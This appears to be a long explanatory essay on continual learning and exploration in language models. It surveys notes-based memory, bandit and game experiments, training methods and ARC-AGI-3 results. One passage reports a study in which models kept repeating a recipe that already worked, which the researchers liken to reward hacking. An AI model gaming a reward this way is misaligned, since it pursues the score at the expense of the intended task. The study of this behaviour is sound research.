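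In Dupoux and colleagues' proposal about learning to learn, System M never changes during the agent's life. They admit in a footnote that this may look extreme, since people acquire learning strategies at school, but reply that a fixed controller can still support learning from teachers. So even this design has a frozen part that governs how the agent learns, and the disagreement with the other camp is partly about how much has to be outside that part. An agent that runs its own tests on a dummy invoice and records the results is already choosing some of its own data, whether or not its weights change.

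### The case for long context and good notes

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, replied to Patel in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*. He expects someone to solve continual learning eventually, as a new type of AI, but argues that current progress doesn't depend on it. Transformer also quotes him making a stronger claim, that companies only need to keep scaling their systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". The two claims need different evidence. The stronger one contradicts Patel directly, while the first could be true even if Patel is right about learning and wrong only about its importance. Models could transform the economy while still learning badly, which is roughly what the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in the same article.

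*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an online essay, gives the most detailed account of how this might work. At the end of each task, the model writes two kinds of text. Short "memories", such as a company's preference for German, go into the context window of every later session. Longer documentation stays on disk for the model to look up when needed. According to the essay, existing versions don't work very well because these texts are hard to write. To write a useful memory, a model has to distinguish what it learned on the job from what it learned in training, and then guess how a fresh copy of itself will respond to the note.

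Its remedy is to train for exactly that. After a task, the developer gives the notes to fresh copies of the model, runs them on further tasks and rewards the original notes according to the results. In a simple form, the reward for notes $m$ tested on $n$ later tasks is

$$R(m) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S_i(m) - \lambda\,|m|,$$

where $S_i(m)$ is a fresh copy's score on task $i$ with the notes available, $|m|$ is the length of the memories and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for length. Most of the later tasks should resemble the first one, with some unrelated ones mixed in so that models also learn when to ignore their notes. This addresses the problem from the three-lever example, because training now rewards information that pays off only in a later job. The scheme is a sketch that the essay's author hadn't tested.

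A context window seems to have enough space for an agent's notes. Suppose it holds a million tokens and a job needs half of them. An agent that does ten jobs a day and adds 1,000 tokens of notes after each would fill the other half in 50 days. If it added only 1,000 tokens a day, that would take 500 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which can use the old notes and compress them. Under this plan, the agent's knowledge of its workplace is stored in the notes, and its general ability improves only when a new model replaces the old one. The essay also suggests that people need to change their long-term memory partly because they can keep only about ten things in mind at once, a limit that models don't share.

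The main objection comes from a commenter on *Prosaic Continual Learning*, who argues that a model can learn the rules of chess from its context window but can't learn to play like the best human players from a similar amount of experience. The commenter doesn't think scaling is on course to change this. Notes let a model look things up using skills it already has, much as it searches the web, whereas a chess master has acquired new skills. The author replies that Claude can already play an invented game after reading its rules and some examples, though with mistakes. If each copy wrote down its mistakes and the reasons for them, the next would play better. That would be real improvement, but the author doesn't establish whether it would go as far as mastery, which was the commenter's concern.

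This makes the same point as Patel's saxophone example, but in a form that someone could measure. Much ordinary work is probably closer to learning that a cost code goes first than to mastering chess, so the prosaic case could be right about a large share of jobs even if the chess objection is correct. A second commenter suggests covering more of the remaining jobs by fine-tuning a model in stages, first for law, then for one country's law, then for one firm. That would change the weights, but on a developer's schedule and not from each day's work.

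*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* takes a third position, rejecting the choice between context and weight changes. It argues that methods for moving lessons from context into weights may be closer than most people assume, in which case the limits of notes may not matter for long.

### Forecasts, and 2026 so far

In August 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said his company had "some evidence" that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems". He gave no date in the remark that Transformer quotes. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, did. The forecasts are hard to compare because the people making them have different achievements in mind:

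| Forecast | What would happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas, quoted by Transformer | Continual learning "gets solved in a satisfying way" | 2026 |
| Patel, Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as well and as quickly as a person | Even odds by 2032 |
| A writer of the scenario *AI 2027*, replying to Patel | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 |
| Patel, December 2025 | AI companies release something partial under the name | 2026, with human level 5 to 10 years later |
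| *Prosaic Continual Learning* | Notes and long context become quite useful | 2026 and 2027 |
| Dupoux and colleagues, March 2026 | Fully autonomous learning over a broad range | Probably decades |

The difference between 2028 and 2032 comes mostly from the expected speed of AI research. *AI 2027* predicts that automated programmers will speed up this research so much that ideas otherwise expected in 2032 will arrive years sooner.

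At the start of October 2026, Douglas's forecast had less than three months left and looked unlikely to come true. Around the middle of the year, Snorkel AI had published an account of work on a test called Continual Learning Bench. One of its researchers, Asawa, said coding agents explore the same code again in every new session, whereas a person stops after a task or two. He said the ability to do likewise "just doesn't exist in coding agents today". The best examples of continual learning in real products given in the Sequoia Capital interview were two models from Cursor, which makes a code editor. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from many users and then updates a shared model in one batch. He counts this as continual learning, but an inefficient kind, because a single user can't teach the model anything specific.

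Whether that is "satisfying" depends on the standard. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was solving and absorb the result without overwriting old memories. Cursor's method, as Javed describes it, doesn't meet the first condition. It is a better fit for Patel's more modest forecast for 2026, although he was thinking of a release by one of the large AI companies.

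### What the two sides predict

The useful measure in this dispute is how much a system gains from keeping its experience, since total scores can't settle it. That gain should be measured on tasks where the system still has room to improve, as AI Engineer (2026) notes in its summary of a conference talk.

If notes are enough, that gain should be positive with fixed weights, and it should grow with each generation of models as they get better at writing and using notes. Training them on the reward above should raise it further. Patel would expect the gain to depend on the subject, so success in programming alone wouldn't refute him. Notes might work well there, because much of what an agent learns is already text, but badly in tasks such as editing for a particular audience.

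The cleanest comparison would give copies of one model the same experience, each in a different form: the full history in the context window, a set of notes, or an update to the weights. If the full history helps but the notes don't, the problem is the note-taking, which better training might fix. If only the weight update helps, that favours Sutton and Javed. If the chess objection is right, this second pattern should appear for deep skills but not for simple facts, so the experiment would need to test both.

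The imitation argument also implies that a model in an unfamiliar field should improve quickly at first and then level off, because its context can replace only a limited amount of real learning. Lambert's stronger claim implies that models will level off later as they get larger, until the difference from people is no longer noticeable. The big world hypothesis implies that in an environment that keeps changing, an agent that stops adapting should fall behind however large it is, and an agent that adapts only through its context should eventually fall behind one that also updates its weights.

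Dupoux and colleagues propose comparing people and machines by how many attempts they need to learn a new video game. They also propose separate tests of whether a system can adapt after a few attempts when rewards are rare, and whether it changes how it learns when the environment changes. They would expect current models to do poorly on these tests. If a model with fixed weights learned an unfamiliar game in as few attempts as a person, that would be evidence against their expectation about quick adaptation. Testing whether the model also gets better at learning such games would require a series of them, with the model keeping its experience from one to the next.

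## Controlled experiments on how models explore

The dispute over context and weights is mostly about what happens to a lesson after an agent has found it. Finding the lesson is a separate problem, because an agent can't record the result of a test it never ran. Researchers often study this problem with bandit problems, such as the lever problems on which Duan and colleagues trained their network. The levers are usually called arms. Each pull earns something and also gives information, so the player often has to choose between the arm that looks most profitable and the one it knows least about.

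The usual measure of performance is regret: what a player would have earned by always pulling the best arm, minus what the player actually earned. If arm $i$ pays with probability $\mu_i$, the best arm pays with probability $\mu^*$ and the player pulls arm $a_t$ at time $t$, the expected regret over $T$ pulls is

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\right].$$

### Why a greedy player gets stuck

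Suppose arm A wins with probability 0.7 and arm B with probability 0.5. A greedy player tries each arm once, then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. A loses on its first pull 30% of the time and B wins on its first pull 50% of the time, so in 15% of runs the player starts with an average of 0 for A and 1 for B. B's average then drifts down towards 0.5, but it can never reach 0, because B has already won once. The player therefore never pulls A again, and A's average stays at 0 however long the game lasts. Pulling B instead of A yields 0.2 fewer wins per pull on average, or about 20 fewer in 100 pulls.

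The same thing happens in some runs where both arms fail at first. If the player breaks ties at random, B is the first arm to give a reward in about 42% of those runs, and the player then stays with it.

One remedy is to add a bonus for uncertainty. The upper confidence bound (UCB) method pulls the arm with the highest score

$$\hat{\mu}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the arm's average so far, $n_i$ is the number of times the player has pulled it and $t$ is the total number of pulls so far. Take the unlucky start again, and suppose that after four pulls B has paid on two of its three. B scores 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63, while A scores 0 + 1.67 = 1.67, so the player goes back to A. Even if B pays every time, the player returns to A by the seventh pull. The bonus on a neglected arm keeps growing, so the player never gives up on one for good.

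Thompson sampling gets a similar effect from randomness. For each arm, it draws a payout rate that is plausible given the evidence, then pulls the arm with the highest draw. If it begins by treating all payout rates as equally likely, it still picks A one time in six after the unlucky start.

### Telling a model to explore

*Can large language models explore in-context?* (Krishnamurthy et al., 2024) tested language models on bandit problems, and later papers emphasise different aspects of the result. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2025) states that models don't explore robustly "without substantial interventions". *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva et al., 2025) states that models can explore, but their performance is sensitive to complex prompting and how the history is summarised. Both descriptions fit a model that has a usable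 strategy but doesn't reliably apply it. The experiments date from early 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

Sasso and colleagues tested whether a few words of instruction would be enough to make models explore. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 bandit problems with three or five arms, and drew each arm's probability of success at random between 0 and 1. One prompt told the model to maximise its reward by pulling the arm with the highest probability of success. The other told it to do so by "finding out which arm" had that probability. With the first prompt, models often settled early on an inferior arm. The second lowered regret significantly, and GPT-4 did best. Since such a small change helped this much, the models could probably already explore but needed to be told to.

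The instruction had limits. In two-armed bandits, GPT-4 with a suitable prompt was competitive with UCB and Thompson sampling when the arms' payout rates differed by 0.4 or more, but it struggled when they differed by 0.2, as A and B do above. Smaller differences take more pulls to detect. A player needs about 46 pulls of each arm before the expected difference between A and B is twice its standard error, compared with about 11 if the rates are 0.7 and 0.3. Perhaps it matters how a model receives its history because the model has to keep accurate counts over that many pulls, which a harness could do with a line of code.

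The same four models had more persistent trouble with a search task, in which they had to find a reward on a five-by-five grid. They reached it with few wasted moves when they could see its location, but did much worse when the location was random and hidden, often returning to squares they had already visited. The most detailed prompt told them to use a record of visited squares to work out where they hadn't been. This helped, but they still didn't carry out the plan well and searched some squares twice. Their developers replaced all four models long ago, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

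A low score in a hard exploration game can also result from something other than poor exploration. Sasso and colleagues tested GPT-4o on seven Atari games in which rewards are rare. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, it correctly identified that it should fetch the key, but it couldn't time its movements and scored 0, compared with 4,753 for human players. In *Freeway*, where it mostly had to keep moving up the screen, it scored 21, compared with 29.6 for human players.

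### Does more thinking help?

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025) suggests that models explore poorly because they think too fast. It uses Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to make new ones. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations (about 1.3%) produce anything, so random mixing mostly fails and players need to think about what the elements mean. The paper compares models with 29,493 people, who made almost 4.7 million attempts, by the average number of new elements discovered. However, the game partly measures knowledge, because a model may already know from its training text that water and earth make mud and not have to explore to find out.

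The same issue arises in the board game Concept, where one player places clues on a board, such as "building", "metal" and the colours of the French flag, and the others guess the concept, here the Eiffel Tower. Gevers and Daelemans (2025), in *Do You Get the Hint?*, collected 100 online games in each of four languages and had seven models play the guesser. On 1,103 English rounds, the models found between 27% and 35% of the concepts, while people found 92%. When both succeeded, the models needed fewer guesses than people. However, the models often stuck with a wrong first idea, and sometimes they repeated an answer that the prompt listed as incorrect.

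That last behaviour is a real failure to use feedback, but the headline gap overstates the difference. The models had ten guesses, whereas the human players had no limit and solved 63% of rounds within ten. (On the other hand, the models saw the final set of clues from the start, which should have made their task easier.)

In a second version, the clues arrived in stages and the models did worse, finding between 21% and 31%. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that models fail to update their interpretations. The set-up could also explain the drop, because the models now had only as many guesses at each stage as the human players had made, and the clue-giver had chosen each new clue in response to a person's mistakes, not the model's.

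Six of the seven models could produce only ten tokens per answer, so they had no room to consider alternatives. The seventh, the reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B, had 1,000 tokens and sometimes used them all before giving an answer. It did no better than the rest. The experiment is good evidence that these 2024 and 2025 models guess badly when they have to answer almost immediately, but it provides little evidence of what a reasoning model would do with enough tokens.

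In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) directly varied the amount of reasoning. Their game has four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player gets between 2 and 15 presses, with some buttons temporarily unavailable, then names the biased button and is scored only on that answer.

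Before any presses, each button has a 25% chance of being the biased one. A single red from a button raises its chance to 37.5%, while a single green cuts it to about 6%. With these settings, the best policy is to always press the available button most likely to be the biased one, which finds the right button in 67.8% of games. Spreading presses evenly does worse, though it might look more exploratory.

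The game allows sampling and inference to be measured separately. To measure sampling, Guiomar and colleagues worked out the best possible answer from the evidence each player had gathered and compared its success rate with 67.8%. The difference is how much the player lost by pressing the wrong buttons. To measure inference, they compared the success rate of that best possible answer with that of the player's actual answer. The two losses add up to the player's total shortfall from 67.8%.

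Fifty people took part in an hour-long live competition, and 46 of them completed all 100 games. They succeeded about 61% of the time, roughly the same as the best model, GPT-5 mini. Among the eight models tested at both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points on average but the sampling loss by only 3.0. Several models with extended reasoning drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose its presses worse than people did, significantly so in all but one condition.

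GPT-5 illustrates both effects. Without extended reasoning, the button it pressed was barely more likely than chance to be the biased one, regardless of what it had seen so far. Its final choice, after 15 rounds, had a 52% chance of being right given the evidence. With extended reasoning, these figures rose to 61% for the presses and 80% for the final choice.

So too little thinking is part of the explanation, but thinking for longer helps a model interpret evidence much more than it helps the model choose what evidence to gather. The open model gpt-oss-20b used more tokens on its presses than on its final answers, so it wasn't neglecting the presses. People and models received the same instructions, so a missing instruction isn't a good explanation. Some of the gap with people may come from invalid presses, such as choosing an unavailable button, which the human version of the game didn't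 allow. Leaving out games with invalid presses hardly changed the pattern among models, though, with reductions of 10.4 points for inference and 3.9 for sampling.

### Choosing what to learn

Bandits and button games give the player a goal, but the clerk who practises on a dummy invoice decides for herself that the system is worth understanding. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) studied this choice of goal with a potion-making game. On each of 144 turns, the player picks one of six potions, guesses which two or four ingredients go into it and in what order, and finds out whether the guess was right. Some recipes share hidden parts with others. A surprise test afterwards covers every potion, plus two new ones whose recipes the player can work out from the rest.

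The comparison used 175 people and 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments. People succeeded in brewing their chosen potion 40% of the time. They tended to learn one recipe after another and then rehearse them in rotation, and they scored 64% on the surprise test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 found a recipe that worked and kept brewing it, so they succeeded more often than people while choosing their own potions but scored lower on the test.

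Molinaro and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system exploits an easy way to get a good score. It's also a reasonable way to play if the goal is to succeed on each turn. The experimenters hadn't told the models or the people that they would need the other recipes later, so people and models do differ in what they do by default. But that isn't evidence that the models couldn't have learned all six recipes. Gemini 2.5 Pro got near-perfect scores on the test for the six original potions, and it came close to people on the two new ones, where people scored only 15%. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, and its drop on the test became somewhat smaller when the experimenters prompted it to reason step by step. Announcing the test in advance would be a simple way to find out how much of the remaining gap is due to the missing instruction.

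The wording of the game mattered for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It generally did poorly, but it improved substantially when the potions became acrobatic moves and the ingredients became actions such as "tuck", even though the structure was the same. Invented words didn't produce the same improvement. Testing only one version of the task could therefore have led to a badly wrong conclusion about what Claude can do.

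People also had a habit that no model shared. Many worked through the ingredients in the order they appeared on the screen, trying the first with the second, then the first with the third, and so on. This saves a person from having to remember every failed recipe. A model can see all its earlier attempts in its context window, so it has less need of the trick, and the lack of it seems a poor reason to call a model's exploration worse. (Shortening the models' context to approximate human memory didn't bring the habit out, so it may simply be something they don't do.)

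All five models now have successors. Molinaro and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, which used computer controls to play the same online version as the human participants, and report that their conclusions held.

### What training changes

If a model fails to explore because it wasn't told to, telling it to should help. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave models this instruction in three text-based worlds: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. They told each model to explore freely for up to 100 steps and gather as much useful information as it could, with no other task. They then counted how many places, objects and possible actions from a list it had discovered. To check whether the discoveries were useful, they gave a summary of them to a small model, Qwen3-4B, and measured how that model's success rate on real tasks changed.

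| Explorer | Share of list discovered | Change in Qwen3-4B's success, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

The small models explored badly even with the instruction, often repeating themselves or stopping early, so their problem was a lack of ability. Ye and colleagues describe the results as an exploration deficit in existing models. That description fits the small models but seems odd for Claude Opus 4.5, which found almost nine tenths of the list without the special training the paper proposes.

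The "task training" in the table is ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a model only for completing tasks. It made the deficit worse by reducing how much both Qwen models discovered. This fits the earlier argument about training on single attempts.

Ye and colleagues therefore added training that rewarded discoveries directly, with one exploration run for every five task runs. Qwen3-4B's average success rose from 73.9% with task training alone to 77.2% with the mixture, and to 79.5% when it could also explore before starting each task. Exploring first had slightly hurt the model that had only task training. The clearest change was in failed attempts, where the rate of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25% and the rate of recovery from errors rose from 0% to 20%. The mixed training also held up best in altered versions of the household, with objects in new places and different conditions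 for using them. Its main drawback is that someone has to list the things worth discovering in each training world.

Jiang and colleagues' method, LaMer, needs no such list. It gives Qwen3-4B up to three attempts at the same task and rewards success on later attempts at a discount. By default, a success on the second attempt counts 0.6 times as much as one on the first, and a success on the third counts 0.36 times as much. Between attempts, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the reward from the next attempt also trains it to write better reflections. This is similar to how *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes training models to write useful notes, except that LaMer's reflections only have to help with another attempt at the same task.

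With the same number of training attempts, LaMer beat ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 percentage points in the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 in Minesweeper and 19 in a simulated online shop. Jiang and colleagues also report better results than ordinary training on harder and previously unseen tasks. The gain in Sokoban more likely comes from learning how to use a failed attempt than from exploration in the usual sense, because the player can see the entire board and has no hidden information to uncover.

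Telling agents to explore more can lower their success. In *Learning to Explore*, Hua, Yue and Ren (2026) told agents operating an Android phone to try alternatives whenever a screen was unfamiliar. They tested four training methods, each at three model sizes between 2 and 8 billion weights. The instruction lowered success in 8 of the 12 cases, including all three trained with LaMer, where success fell by 3 to 5 points. The same kind of instruction had helped GPT-4 with bandits. Trying another arm in a bandit uses one pull, whereas a wrong tap on a phone can leave the agent on a different screen with more irrelevant text in its context.

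Their own method, exploration-aware policy optimization, tries to teach an agent when exploring is worthwhile. At each step, the agent writes down what it wants to find out, a summary of what it has seen so far and its next action. A second model estimates how useful the agent's memory is for completing the task, with and without the new screen. The method multiplies the estimate that includes the new screen by $\gamma^2$, because exploring takes at least one step to see something and another to use it. The reward then uses the higher of the two values. If $\gamma$ were 0.9 and the estimate for the current memory were 0.5, adding the new screen would have to raise the estimate above about 0.62 to increase the reward.

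The agent also trains on examples of returning to the previous screen, so that a bad guess doesn't ruin the attempt. A phone's back button makes this easy, but an agent may not be able to undo other mistakes, such as paying the wrong invoice.

The 8-billion-weight version succeeded on 82% of the phone tasks, compared with 61% for LaMer, and on 64% of desktop computer tasks, compared with 56%. Hua and colleagues also report that agents trained on the phone tasks carried over to the desktop without further training. These gains are meaningful only within the paper, because its set-up evidently differs in difficulty from that of Ye and colleagues. On the household tasks that both papers use, the exploration-aware model scored 76%, while Ye and colleagues got 85% from a smaller model with ordinary task training alone.

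Exploration can also improve training itself. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a solution only if the model produces it at least once. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) noticed that adding randomness to a model's actions often produces the same action with trivial variations. In one phone task, the agent had to change a file's type through a drop-down menu, and its 16 sampled taps landed on slightly different parts of the wrong box. Their method uses a lot of randomness when the model writes a short strategy in words, then less when it chooses an action that follows the strategy. During training, the model also sees strategies that failed earlier and has to propose something different.

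On a set of hard programming problems, the untrained model could solve 69% at least once in 2,048 tries. Ordinary training reached 64%, within that ceiling, and strategy-guided training reached 73%, so the model had learned to solve problems that were effectively out of its reach before. The advantage carried over to unseen tasks, where the scores were:

| Unseen tasks | Before training | Ordinary training | Strategy-guided training |
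|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 13.5% | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| Phone control | 16.7% | 21.9% | 36.7% |
| Simulated household robot | 42.6% | 46.0% | 60.8% |
| Tools for everyday apps | 47.8% | 49.3% | 66.6% |

These are new tasks in worlds the models had trained on, with only a few unfamiliar apps among the phone tasks. The scores also measure what the models gained from a better search during training. Szot and colleagues switched off reflection on earlier strategies for the final tests, so the results don't show that the trained models would explore an unfamiliar system better on their own. The method also needs a model that can already come up with sensible strategies. It helped models with 4 and 8 billion weights, but one with 600 million scored close to 0% with or without it.

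## Tests in unfamiliar games without instructions

In nearly all of these experiments, the model knew what it was supposed to achieve. It isn't told this in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark, or standard test for AI systems, of 135 small video games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation designed for it. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published at the launch on 25 March, players get no instructions, rules or stated goals, and have to carry what they learn on each level into harder ones. These games resemble the clerk's first day with the invoicing system more closely than a bandit problem does.

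The best AI models scored below 1% when the test launched, and in September one scored 99.9%. Models improved a great deal in between, but ARC Prize also began letting them keep more of their own play in memory, so the two scores were obtained under different conditions.

### The games and the people who tested them

The ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn. The possible actions are five keys, an undo and a click on any cell, but each game uses only some of them. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go", so players can rely only on very basic knowledge, such as that objects stay in one piece when they move and that some objects pursue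 goals.

Without instructions, a player has to press keys to find out what they do and work out what counts as winning. The first level of each game is an easy tutorial that a player can sometimes pass by luck. In one game, ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 tries. Later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. To keep the games different from each other, the designers checked whether one program could solve two games while being at most half as long as two separate programs. If it could, they considered the games too similar.

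ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Each person had one attempt at a game, without instructions, and was paid a fixed fee, plus $5 if they finished it. A game could enter the benchmark only if at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished every level.

This is what ARC Prize means by saying that humans score 100%, although most attempts by people failed. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the 25 public games, which total 342 attempts, of which 145 (42%) reached the end. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. The other 110 games are hidden, and ARC Prize scores commercial models on 55 of them.

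### How the score works

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. Thinking is free, since only moves that affect the game count. If the human baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent finishes it in $a_l$, the current version of the paper defines the level score as

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. For an agent that finishes the first $k$ of a game's $n$ levels, the game score is

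$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right),$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all games. The first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. (As printed, the formula lets a level score reach 1.15², or about 1.32. The paper's text and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* both give the maximum as 1.15.)

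Suppose a game has six levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions. An agent finishes level 1 in 20 actions, level 2 in 25 and level 3 in 40, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, so its game score is

$$E = \frac{1(1) + 2(0.64) + 3(0.25)}{1+2+3+4+5+6} = \frac{3.03}{21} \approx 14\%.$$

Had it played all three levels at the baseline speed, it would have scored 6/21, or 29%.

ARC Prize revised the human baseline, $h_l$, in April. At launch, it came from the second-best player. On at least one level, an unlucky early choice made the lowest possible number of actions unreachable, so one lucky player could set a baseline that others had no fair chance of matching. The baseline now comes from the median player, or the slower of the middle two if the number of players is even. The revision also raised the maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%.

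The median covers only people who finished the level. On the last level of sp80, which 2 of 12 people finished, the slower of those two sets the baseline. A score of 100% therefore means playing as efficiently as a typical person who succeeds, which is a higher standard than matching the typical tester. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's logs to estimate that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

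### Why the first models failed

At launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest score on the hidden games, 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. After the revision, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%. An agent can make some progress and still score this low. For example, an agent that finishes only the first level of a seven-level game, in twice the baseline number of actions, gets 0.9% for that game.

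ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes three common failures in 160 replays of two slightly later models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.43%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.18%).

The most frequent failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, Opus had seen by step 4 that one key rotated a container, and by step 6 that another poured or dipped paint. It never combined the two observations to solve the game, which required turning the container the right way and then dipping it to copy a target picture in the corner.

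Models also mistook the games for ones from their training data, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 played ls20, which is about combining keys, as if it were Breakout. The designers had tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games, so the models wasted actions on tests that made sense only in other games.

In the third kind of failure, a model finished a level without learning how the game worked. The clearest case is Opus's run on ka59, a game with two target outlines and two characters that the player can switch between. Opus finished level 1 in 37 actions despite wrongly treating a click as a way to teleport the active character. Level 2 required matching shapes and pushing them. Opus kept its theory about clicking but made it more specific, deciding that it should click each target to fill it, and it never recovered.

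Opus scored 2.04% on the game. Since ka59 has seven levels, finishing the first at baseline speed is worth 1/28, or 3.6%, so the score implies a baseline of about 28 actions. Opus needed only about nine more actions than the median person who finished the level. Neither Opus nor an observer could have learned from the level 1 result that the theory was wrong. The clerk could make the same mistake if an invoice went through after she had changed two things at once. She would need to try another dummy invoice to find out which change mattered, and Opus didn't run the equivalent test.

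People found ka59 hard too. Three of the ten testers finished it, but five got no further than level 1, where Opus also stopped. Opus's failure on this game therefore doesn't show a difference between models and people, although the benchmark as a whole clearly did at the time.

GPT-5.5 failed the same game in a different way, correctly describing the two outlines and the second character but never committing to a plan based on them. ARC Prize sees this as a general difference between the models, with Opus settling too quickly on a wrong theory and GPT-5.5 repeatedly reconsidering. If so, "explore more" would be good advice for Opus but bad advice for GPT-5.5.

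The evidence for these patterns is qualitative, and ARC Prize doesn't report how often each failure occurred. Coding agents reviewed the logs first, and people then checked their findings. GPT-5.5's official runs didn't return its reasoning, so its explanations come from separate runs in a mode meant to elicit them. The test itself also had a problem that the replays didn't reveal.

### The experiment with two settings

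In July, OpenAI was puzzled that its newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the hidden games. Its researchers checked the input the model received on each turn and found two things missing.

The first was the private reasoning that models like Sol write out before they answer, which the official harness discarded after every action. Sol could still see its earlier moves and the short notes accompanying them, but not the plans and conclusions behind them. In effect, it had to work out the game again on every turn.

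The second was the older part of the game, because the harness deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A single frame is 64 × 64 = 4,096 characters, so the history could hold about 42 frames at most, fewer than many games take. In one of the replays above, Opus needed 227 steps to discover a new mechanic in the game ar25, and afterwards began inventing rules about punching holes. Forgetting may have caused some of this, although nobody seems to have rerun Opus 4.7 to check.

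OpenAI then ran Sol on the 25 public games under both conditions. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with its reasoning retained and compaction in place of deletion. In the second condition, it also produced about a sixth as many output tokens and spent less time thinking before each action.

Both runs used the same weights and games, and Sol got no extra information about how to play in the second. The difference in their results therefore measures how much Sol lost by forgetting what it had already worked out. Forgetting can be mistaken for an inability to explore, because a model that keeps forgetting its conclusions will repeat tests and abandon good plans, which looks much like having no strategy when the game is replayed.

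OpenAI ran the experiment itself and had an interest in the result. For the final comparison, it changed both settings, retained reasoning and compaction, without reporting a separate score for each, so how much each contributed is unknown. Because the games are public, Sol's training data may also have included material about them. That could have raised both scores, but it doesn't explain the gap between them well.

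The 38.3% from the July experiment is also a poor figure to compare with other models' scores on the hidden games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made that comparison, reporting the experiment as a claim to have beaten Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.16% five days earlier, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. It is unclear which way the comparison is biased, because the ARC-AGI-3 paper describes the hidden games as significantly harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones, are consistent with the paper's description.

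### GPT-6 Astra and later models

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the hidden games with two harnesses. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

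| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort settings. When both harnesses ran at maximum effort, the memory features added 36 points. The improvement in the model is the rise within the same harness, from Sol's 7.8% in July to Astra's 62.7% in September. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news coverage, including TNW's own, had widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the effect of the harness with the improvement in the model.

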